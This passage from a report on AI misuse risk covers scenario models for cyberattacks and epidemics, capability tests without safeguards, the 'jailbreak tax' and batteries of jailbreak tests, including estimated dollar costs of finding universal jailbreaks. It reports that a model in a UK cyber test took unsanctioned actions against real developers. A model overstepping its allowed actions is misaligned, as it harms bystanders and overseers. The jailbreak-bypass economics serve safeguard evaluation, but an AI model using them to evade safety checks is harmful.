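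One scenario needed 50 such estimates from each person, so the human experts covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation then carries the uncertainty through to the total. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are multiplied with each other rather than offset by an optimist's low ones.

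The result is a distribution of possible losses, which is heavily skewed for the human experts. Their mean estimate of risk with AI was above the 75th percentile, so more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean. A few very bad outcomes account for much of the expected loss, and a planner who looked only at the median would miss them.

Human and simulated experts also disagreed about the one scenario they both assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together could widen the gap in the estimated increase in risk to more than a factor of ten. Eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts, and SaferAI concludes that the results for these scenarios may be systematically too low.

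The two decreases in the table are doubtful as well. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. However, they tended to replace wide, skewed ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if AI changes nothing. Suppose a payment is probably about $1 million but has a 5% chance of being $20 million, which gives a mean of $1.95 million. An estimator who answers "about $1 million" nearly halves the mean without making any judgement about AI. The idea that AI mainly slows skilled attackers down is also hard to reconcile with the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025, which gave Claude most of the work in its espionage campaign.

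The large increase for phishing has a different weakness. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or money), so the experts had to infer how well an AI can deceive people from how well it solves technical puzzles. The estimate could well be right, since the simulated experts pointed to AI's existing ability to write personalised emails, but the benchmark scores provide little evidence for it.

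SaferAI recommends against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The direction of change is more useful, and expected losses rise further when SaferAI assumes an AI that can do every task in both benchmarks. Such an AI was hypothetical in October 2025, when the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%. Given its results in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra is probably closer to that hypothetical system than to the AI of October 2025.

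Other simplifications could push the estimates either way. The models leave out improvements in defence, which makes their estimates too pessimistic if defenders adopt AI quickly. They also leave out feedback between the factors. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about the work, pointed out that the number of attacks might rise sharply if one kind became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more if they were losing a lot of money. One of the modellers agreed, and called the independence of the parameters a limiting assumption. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which applies a similar approach to programs that spread themselves between computers, also attaches high uncertainty to all of its estimates because it drew on few experts and fragmentary evidence.

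### Adding safeguards to a scenario model

SaferAI's models contain no safeguards and assume that every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by jailbreaking a closed model or by modifying an open-weight one. SaferAI justifies this by arguing that even leading AI models remain prone to jailbreaks. It suggests that later versions multiply by an access factor, the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted use.

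That factor has to apply to the uplift and not to the whole loss, because attackers who fail to get access can still attack without AI. If $q$ is the access factor:

$$R_{\text{post}} = R_{\text{none}} + q\,(R_{\text{pre}} - R_{\text{none}})$$

In the ransomware example, an access factor of 20% gives an expected loss of $6.3 million a year, which is $3.3 million more than without AI. Multiplying the whole $19.4 million by an access factor of 10% would give $1.9 million, which is too low because it also reduces the losses criminals would cause without AI.

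A measured attack success rate can be very different from the access factor $q$. The same rate is consistent with a $q$ close to zero or close to one, depending on how many times an attacker tries each request. For example, 8.5% of test requests got past Astra's refusals. If an attack needs five answers, attempts are independent and no other safeguard intervenes, an attacker who tries each request once has almost no chance of getting all five. With ten tries per request the chance is 7%, and with fifty it is 94%.

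Risk also depends on whether the same people get access at every stage. In the example, the average chance of success without AI is 3%. It rises to 4.6% if 20% of attackers have a universal jailbreak that unlocks help with all three stages, but only to 4.1% if each attacker has a separate 20% chance of getting help at each stage. The universal jailbreak therefore causes about 40% more uplift, even though the access rate at each stage is the same in both cases. A safeguard test that reports only an average rate for each type of request would not reveal this difference.

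### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Of the experts, 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants directly estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain capabilities or if governments and companies adopted certain protections.

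| Condition | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA-synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The protections in the last row apply together. Leading models would need closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

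AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk in the influenza scenario, and the protections remove 0.85 of them, or 89% of the added risk. Since an epidemic counts only if it kills more than 100,000 people, the added risk amounts to at least 950 expected deaths a year before the protections and 100 after. (The 0.4% belongs with the 1.25% and not with the 1.5%, which is for another capability.)

The 89% comes from comparing medians, so it may not match what a typical expert would say if asked for the share directly. It also gives little indication of how much of the benefit comes from safeguards on AI. DNA screening would obstruct attackers who don't use AI, so the package could also lower the risk that exists without AI. If screening alone would cut that risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 percentage points with all the protections in place, and the package would have removed 79%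 of AI's contribution. Developers who quote the study to show that their safeguards work would also be taking credit for closed weights and a law on DNA orders.

The experts were also wrong about when the capabilities would arrive. Most did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' answers are taken literally, their forecast for 2028 should therefore have been about 1.5%.

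In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey of 30 proven forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken after o3 had passed that test. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey's slightly broader definition also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. Different respondents could explain part of the gap between the surveys, but 1.5% still looks too high as an estimate of the risk implied by that test result.

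The two surveys produced similar forecasts for questions about practical laboratory skill. In the later survey, the median risk was 1.3% if half of novices with AI could complete a set of core laboratory tasks. Experts in the earlier survey gave 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The forecasts seem more consistent when they are based on what people can do in a laboratory than when they are based on an AI's test score.

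### The limits of expert forecasts

A conditional forecast makes a claim about safeguards and capabilities explicit enough to dispute. Someone who thinks 0.4% is too low can ask whether the respondents were too confident in closed weights, refusals or DNA screening. But the forecast has no track record, and a decade without such an epidemic would hardly help anyone choose between forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% annual risk, although the second is five times as high. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years would be 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

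Medians also hide how much forecasters disagree. In the later survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model was safe to release, depending on which respected expert's forecast it used.

The survey allowed one check of the forecasts' accuracy, because Parry and colleagues asked for predictions of the results of a laboratory trial that was still running. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and 5.2% did. The forecast for novices with just the internet was 12%, and the actual figure was 6.6%. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40% for the AI group, while the proven forecasters said 16%. The groups were too small to support firm conclusions about the ranking, but knowing the laboratory work well did not obviously help people predict how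 novices would manage.

Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range narrowed considerably, but the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so the narrowing may not mean that the forecasts became more accurate. Respondents did expect the risk to rise if AI became more helpful in the laboratory. If a repeat trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median forecast would rise to 0.7%.

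These conditional forecasts may not isolate the effect of a capability. A forecaster told to assume that AI matches top virologists by early 2026 may also reasonably infer that AI is advancing quickly in general and that the models of 2028 will be much stronger. Some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect that inference. If so, removing help with virology from one model would reduce risk by less than the forecasts suggest.

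Cyber forecasts are easier to check because attacks are frequent, but the data are poor. As SaferAI notes, criminals do not publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, so the success rate of an attack is hard to establish even afterwards. Individual estimates are also fallible. One expert on SaferAI's own panel put the risk with AI at a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

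### Which models can use a jailbreak rate

Each approach asks for a different kind of evidence about safeguards:

| | Uplift model | Scenario model | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements from experts | Attempts, damage, persistence, and chance of success over time | Attackers, attempts, chance of success at each stage, and damage | The final probability |
| Use of capability tests | Help experts draw the success curve | Set the level of AI that experts consider | Define the condition |
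| Evidence about safeguards | Time needed to obtain a given number of answers | Share of attackers who get access | A statement that safeguards are in place |

None of the three can use a success rate per request directly. The uplift model comes closest to using test results as they are, because a red team can record how long it spends getting answers. Testers can also convert a success rate into a time if they record how long each attempt takes. At an 8.5% success rate and 20 minutes per attempt, one answer takes about four hours on average, and 100 answers take 49 eight-hour days. This again assumes independent attempts, and an attacker who learned from failures would need less time.

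The time needed to evade safeguards can be converted into an access factor, $q$, for a scenario model. In the earlier example of novices whose persistence averages 50 days, safeguards that take 50 days to evade let through 37% of those who would have finished with an unguarded model, so $q$ is about 0.37. Ransomware groups may be more patient, and they can spread the work of finding a jailbreak over hundreds of attacks, so a developer would need to estimate their persistence separately.

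Both conversions fail once a universal jailbreak is for sale, because the buyer's access factor is then close to one. Any of these models must therefore include an estimate of how often such a jailbreak will circulate and for how long, and red teams measure only part of that.

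## Capability tests without safeguards, and what a jailbreak recovers

Both the uplift model and the scenario models need an estimate of what an attacker could do with an AI model that had no safeguards. Researchers get that estimate by testing the pre-mitigation model, either giving it to people who attempt a task or letting it attempt a simulated attack alone. Anyone who combines this estimate with a red team's results has to decide whether a jailbroken model is as capable as one without safeguards, and for many jailbreaks and models it is less capable.

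### Why testers switch off the safeguards

When a model with safeguards fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the safeguards may have stopped it. Testers need to know which explanation is right, because a jailbreak can get around a refusal but cannot give the model an ability it lacks. They ask the developer to switch off the classifiers or to supply a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. The score then estimates how much harm the model could enable if its safeguards failed completely, for example because someone stole the weights.

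This is a ceiling only if the testers get the model's best performance. A model with its classifiers off may still refuse because of its training, and a low limit on tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) can also hide what it can do. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates their ability. Its longer tests allow 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that.

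Tests without safeguards carry their own risks. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts on two simulated networks with seven models. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5, running without its classifiers, took 17 of them. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now controls internet access more tightly and monitors tests as they run. It had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Tests without internet access are safer but may underestimate the danger.

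### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict. At the time, it was the largest test of whether AI helps novices do complex laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

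Participants had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no teacher or instructions. They had to work out the methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
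|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI did not measurably help people finish, but so few finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw, doubling the odds of success would have raised completion to about 12%, and they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting that increase. A standard calculation suggests a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

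After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. The same statistical model gives a multiple of only 1.32 for finishing the core sequence, so multiplying 1.4 across its three tasks, which would nearly triple the chance of finishing, overstates the effect.

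Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

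The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models had a very large effect on such tasks when people with four hours of AI training used them. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because a null result may not apply to stronger models, though a clear positive result probably would. Better models could correct the wrong DNA sequences, but they might help novices less with handling equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

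To argue that a new model gives novices little help, a developer would need to repeat the trial with that model, using more participants and giving them more practice with AI. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The completion rates therefore cannot be used as the chance of success in a real attempt, which is an input to the uplift model.

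### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyber tests can leave out the human user, because the model can carry out the whole attack. AISI's main example is a range, or simulated computer network, called The Last Ones. To complete it, a model has to break through a company's internal network in 32 steps and steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, so that failed attempts still measure progress.

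In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six times out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished three times.

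Ten attempts are too few to rank these models by completions alone. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. Better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview had improved is that it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had not completed.

In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of the time would succeed at 96.3% of the steps it tried, and one that finished 60% of the time would succeed at 98.4%. A model can therefore look harmless when tested on a complete attack shortly before it becomes dangerous, which is a good reason to also report the number of steps completed.

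AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with cyber safeguards disabled, both models succeeded in every completed run. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

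The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the amateurs in SaferAI's cyber scenarios, who have up to $1,000 to spend, could afford several runs if they could get the model without safeguards.

### From a simulated network to a defended one

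The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. The network has no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once inside, but that the result does not show how well it would do against well-defended ones.

A rough calculation shows how much a security team could matter. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a team that then stopped the attack. An attacker would complete all 32 steps unnoticed about 19% of the time, so a model that finished the undefended range in 60% of attempts would succeed in about 12%. An attacker who targeted fifty similar companies would still succeed against about six. A model might also learn to trigger fewer alerts if alerts had consequences.

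Zero Energy closes part of the gap by including automated protection on individual computers. It still has no team watching the network, no real users and no cloud services. Testers also had to turn off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

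Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. An undefended simulated network may be a reasonable comparison for a small firm with nobody watching its network at night.

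### When a jailbroken model gives a poor answer

A jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards does not always recover everything the model could do without them. Measuring how much it recovers is difficult, because judging a weapons answer takes expertise and the grader also needs to know how well the model would have answered without safeguards. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers.

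They made models treat those questions as forbidden, either through instructions or further training, or by rewording mathematics problems so that they mentioned crimes. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy before. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy lost:

$$t=\frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the original accuracy and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is the accuracy on the questions that the jailbroken model answers. Refusals don't count as wrong answers, so the tax measures answer quality separately from the chance of getting past the safeguards.

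The accuracy losses ranged from almost nothing to just over 90%. The largest was on grade-school mathematics, with a version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The original model answered 93.9% of the questions correctly, so a 91% loss left it answering about 8% correctly. A high success rate at getting past the safeguards did not predict a small loss. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks obtained answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy still fell by up to 26%.

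One example in the paper is a mathematics problem about contraband shipments. The correct answer is 20 kilograms, but the jailbroken model explained its working in detail and got 7. A test that counted non-refusals would record this as a successful jailbreak. In a biological project, a confident error like this could set a novice back by weeks.

Tests that count non-refusals therefore overstate risk whenever jailbreaks make the answers worse. Better tests grade the content of the answers. Clymer and colleagues use a scale from useless to fully helpful, while other researchers grade how specific an answer is or whether someone could act on it. These grades depend on the grader's expertise, and an AI judge may mistake detail for correctness.

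### How the loss shrinks in stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives developers good reason not to rely on the jailbreak tax for extra protection. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of prompting for each answer and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker might.

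The accuracy figures are averages across the five question sets, calculated from the paper's results. The share lost is the average of the five separate losses.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11% |
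| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 84% | 76% | 8% |

Many of these jailbreaks disguise the request, so the model has to work out the disguise before it can answer. Stronger models usually manage this, but weaker ones often fail. On all five sets, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning outperforms an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5. Even after the jailbreak tax, an attacker can therefore get better results from the best model than from a weaker model without any safeguards.

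Even the 8% figure comes mostly from one set of questions, about planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. The average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%. However, multiple-choice questions understate the damage, because a model that guesses will get a quarter of four-option questions right on average.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement in larger models. The two results may be compatible, because the loss may start to shrink only above a certain level of ability. The largest Llama model in the earlier study scored about 83% on a standard set of biology questions, almost the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later one. The studies also used different jailbreaks, and Zhu and colleagues tested models from only one company.

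Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 biology research tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with individual losses ranging from about 2% to 76%. The method for adapting the jailbreaks was crude, and a determined attacker might find a method that lowers the score less.

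Small losses could also add up over a long attack. If a jailbreak made each of 32 steps 2% less likely to succeed, a model that would otherwise finish 60% of the time would finish only 31% of the time, assuming it could not recover from a failed step. That would reduce risk, but a developer could not infer it from a test on single questions and would have to run the long task with the jailbreak in place. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases give no credit for lost capability without tests of the specific model, jailbreak and task.

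### Combining the chance of bypass with what remains

In its simplest form, the severity that an attacker can reach is a product:

$$S_{\text{accessible}}=S_{\text{pre}}\times b\times k$$

$S_{\text{pre}}$ is the severity measured on the unguarded model, $b$ is the chance that a request gets past the safeguards, and $k$ is the share of capability that remains when it does. Suppose a developer replaces an older model with a more capable one and improves its safeguards at the same time. These numbers are invented:

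| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks the unguarded model can do, out of 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Chance of bypass | 60% | 40% |
| Capability retained | 65% | 95% |
| **Accessible tasks, on average** | **15.6** | **30.4** |

The severity within an attacker's reach has nearly doubled, although a report on the safeguards alone would show that bypasses had fallen by a third. The developer would have to cut the chance of bypass to about 21% to return that severity to its old level. If the developer assumed that jailbreaks still destroyed 35% of the model's capability, it would estimate 20.8 accessible tasks instead of 30.4.

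Zhu and colleagues measured both factors for attacks on Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past the classifiers. The strongest, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded them for 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, and the models kept more than 95% of their accuracy, so $b \times k$ is at least 87%. Some of the more elaborate disguises evaded the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time but left the model with about two thirds of its capability, so $b \times k$ is roughly 35% to 60%.

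These products are probably too high, because the test counted every exchange that the classifier did not block, which would include refusals by the model. The accuracy figures come from harmless questions, so the calculation also assumes that jailbreaks lower accuracy by the same amount on harmful ones.

If an attacker gets three independent tries per request, the newer model's chance of bypass in the invented example rises from 40% to 78%, and the number of accessible tasks rises from 30.4 to about 60. More tries bring the chance of bypass close to 100%, but they improve the answers less, especially if the attacker cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Even with unlimited tries, such an attacker could get at most 26 of the older model's 40 tasks, compared with 76 of the newer model's 80. Limits on repeated attempts, such as account bans, therefore protect more as the jailbreak tax disappears.

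## Tests against batteries of known attacks

Testers often estimate the chance of bypass in that calculation with a battery, a fixed set of harmful requests and known jailbreaks that they run automatically against many models. Batteries take little effort to run and put every model through the same attacks, so they are good at exposing weak safeguards. They are worse at showing that a safeguard is strong, because a real attacker can try attacks that the battery leaves out.

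### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran such a battery against four leading models. They assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical help that has little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed those requests. The other half are less technical but openly state a harmful purpose.

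The testers also collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The testers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500.

Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the testers dropped weak attacks in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. To count as universal, it had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 requests. The first stage probably eliminated few good attacks, since an attack with a 75% chance of success on each request would pass it about 97% of the time.

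| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-composed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

An expert-composed attack was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any model, so a specialist with one target could probably do better. However, the expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as the random ones. Random search therefore seems a reasonable way to find the domains where a model is weak, though it greatly understates the weakness.

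Newer models were not always better protected. Expert composition produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had none in any domain. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences.

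Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but this may be partly because the automated grader missed successful attacks. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the grader counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed 33% for every attack, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, which is below the cut-off. The misses cannot be that uniform, given the ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 and Gemini also blocked most plain biological requests before the model began to answer, which suggests real protection. Still, finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of protection in biology than in cyber, where the grader missed only 11% of successes.

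Alongside the results, Timm and colleagues published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if none of these jailbreaks, or easily discovered variants of them, can reliably obtain practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Meeting the standard requires only defences that other developers have described publicly and already use. A model that fails therefore has a weakness its developer could have avoided.

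Passing is much weaker evidence that the model is secure. The standard excludes adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies until they succeed. Timm and colleagues left them out because they are expensive to run at this scale, but acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. One of the excluded methods is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested against Anthropic's classifiers. The battery also covers only chat, so it cannot show whether safeguards would stop a model partway through a long hacking task.

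Developers received an unredacted report before publication, so they could pass a later round by fixing these particular weaknesses. The fixes would improve the safeguards, but passing would not show that the safeguards work against unfamiliar attacks.

### How a count of jailbreaks becomes a cost

The testers calculated the costs for Grok and Gemini by dividing what they spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at an average of $58 each imply about $3,700 of spending.

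An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the average can make the first one look too cheap. If all 63 are variants of two or three ideas, an attacker has fewer separate chances to find one than the count suggests. The attacker also has to check that a promising jailbreak is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore built a second estimate for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak:

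$$\text{cost} \approx c \times n \times m \times r$$

Here $c$ is the price of a query, $n$ is the average number of queries spent on each candidate, $m$ is the number of candidates per universal jailbreak, and $r$ corrects for near-duplicates and equals 1 if all successful attacks are distinct.

Suppose a query costs two cents. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, and one in five does well enough to be worth confirming. Confirmation takes another 95 requests, for a total of 103, the number Timm and colleagues calculate for a reasonably reliable test of the 75% cut-off. The average candidate then needs 27 queries, or 54 cents. If one candidate in 50 is universal and the correction for duplicates is a factor of four, the attacker tests 200 candidates on average, at an expected cost of $108. Running all 103 requests on every candidate would cost $412.

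With the real data, this estimate ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok in the four domains where the testers found universal jailbreaks, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. The choice of method matters most for Grok's cyber safeguards, for which FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24, while the estimate for a single attacker is $206.

The assumptions about screening also have a large effect. Without a screen, the median cost across the domains is $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini. With a screen of three requests, it falls to $122 for Grok and $285 for Gemini. The estimated cost also falls when the cut-off for "universal" rises, partly because a very reliable jailbreak takes fewer requests to confirm. This result is hard to accept, because an attacker would hardly expect to pay less for a better jailbreak. The order of the models stayed the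 same under every setting, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

The testers found no successful attacks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could not calculate an average cost per success directly. They instead assumed the highest success rate that was still plausible given these results, which gives a lower limit on the average cost. The same $14,200 limit applies to Grok and Gemini in biology. The limit depends mostly on how much the testers searched. The true cost could be much higher, or much lower for an attack outside the battery.

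An attacker could also succeed for less than the average cost. If the true average were $14,200 and every dollar bought the same chance of success, someone who spent $1,000 would have about a 7% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Someone who spent $30,000, the top of the novice budget in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, would have about an 88% chance. A result of "over $14,200" therefore does not show that the search is beyond such a novice's budget.

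All of these estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They count only the price of queries, not the work of building the tools or the cost of replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without the tools, the figures can be used to compare how hard different models are to jailbreak, but not as absolute prices.

### What zero successes can rule out

If a share $p$ of the attacks in a pool would work, the chance that $n$ independent random draws all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

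$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 draws, the limit is about 0.3%. The testers could easily have missed a smaller share of working attacks. If one attack in a thousand worked, they would still have had a 37% chance of finding none.

A limit of 0.3% still allows for up to 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The calculation also applies only to random draws from this pool. The 500 expert-composed attacks give a limit of about 0.6%, if they are a fair sample of what that one red-teamer might have composed. Another expert, or the same one after a month of practice, might succeed more often.

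The 1,000 random attacks may not be independent, because they were spread across 23 basic approaches and attacks that share an approach may succeed or fail together. If only the approach mattered, the test would amount to 23 independent observations, and 23 failures would be consistent with up to about 12% of comparable approaches working. The true limit probably lies between this figure and the one for 1,000 independent attacks. To support a stronger claim, a developer would learn more from adding new kinds of attack than from testing another 9,000 combinations of the old ones.

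Even when a test finds no universal jailbreaks, some attacks may still have gotten harmful answers. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would not count as universal, but it could give an attacker most of the help they wanted. A developer who cites the leaderboard's count of zero universal jailbreaks should therefore also report how often the partly successful attacks worked.

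### Repeated attempts and failures that go together

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts sounds strong. If attempts are independent, however, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

With 300 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the safeguard would have to block about 99.95% of attempts.

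The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker tests 54 models with chemical and biological jailbreaks, some of which span several messages, and reports the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt. The columns for 20 attempts are calculated from those rates, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 20 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 20 attempts |
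|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 25% | 2.9% | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 37% | 3.3% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 69% | 6.2% | 72% |

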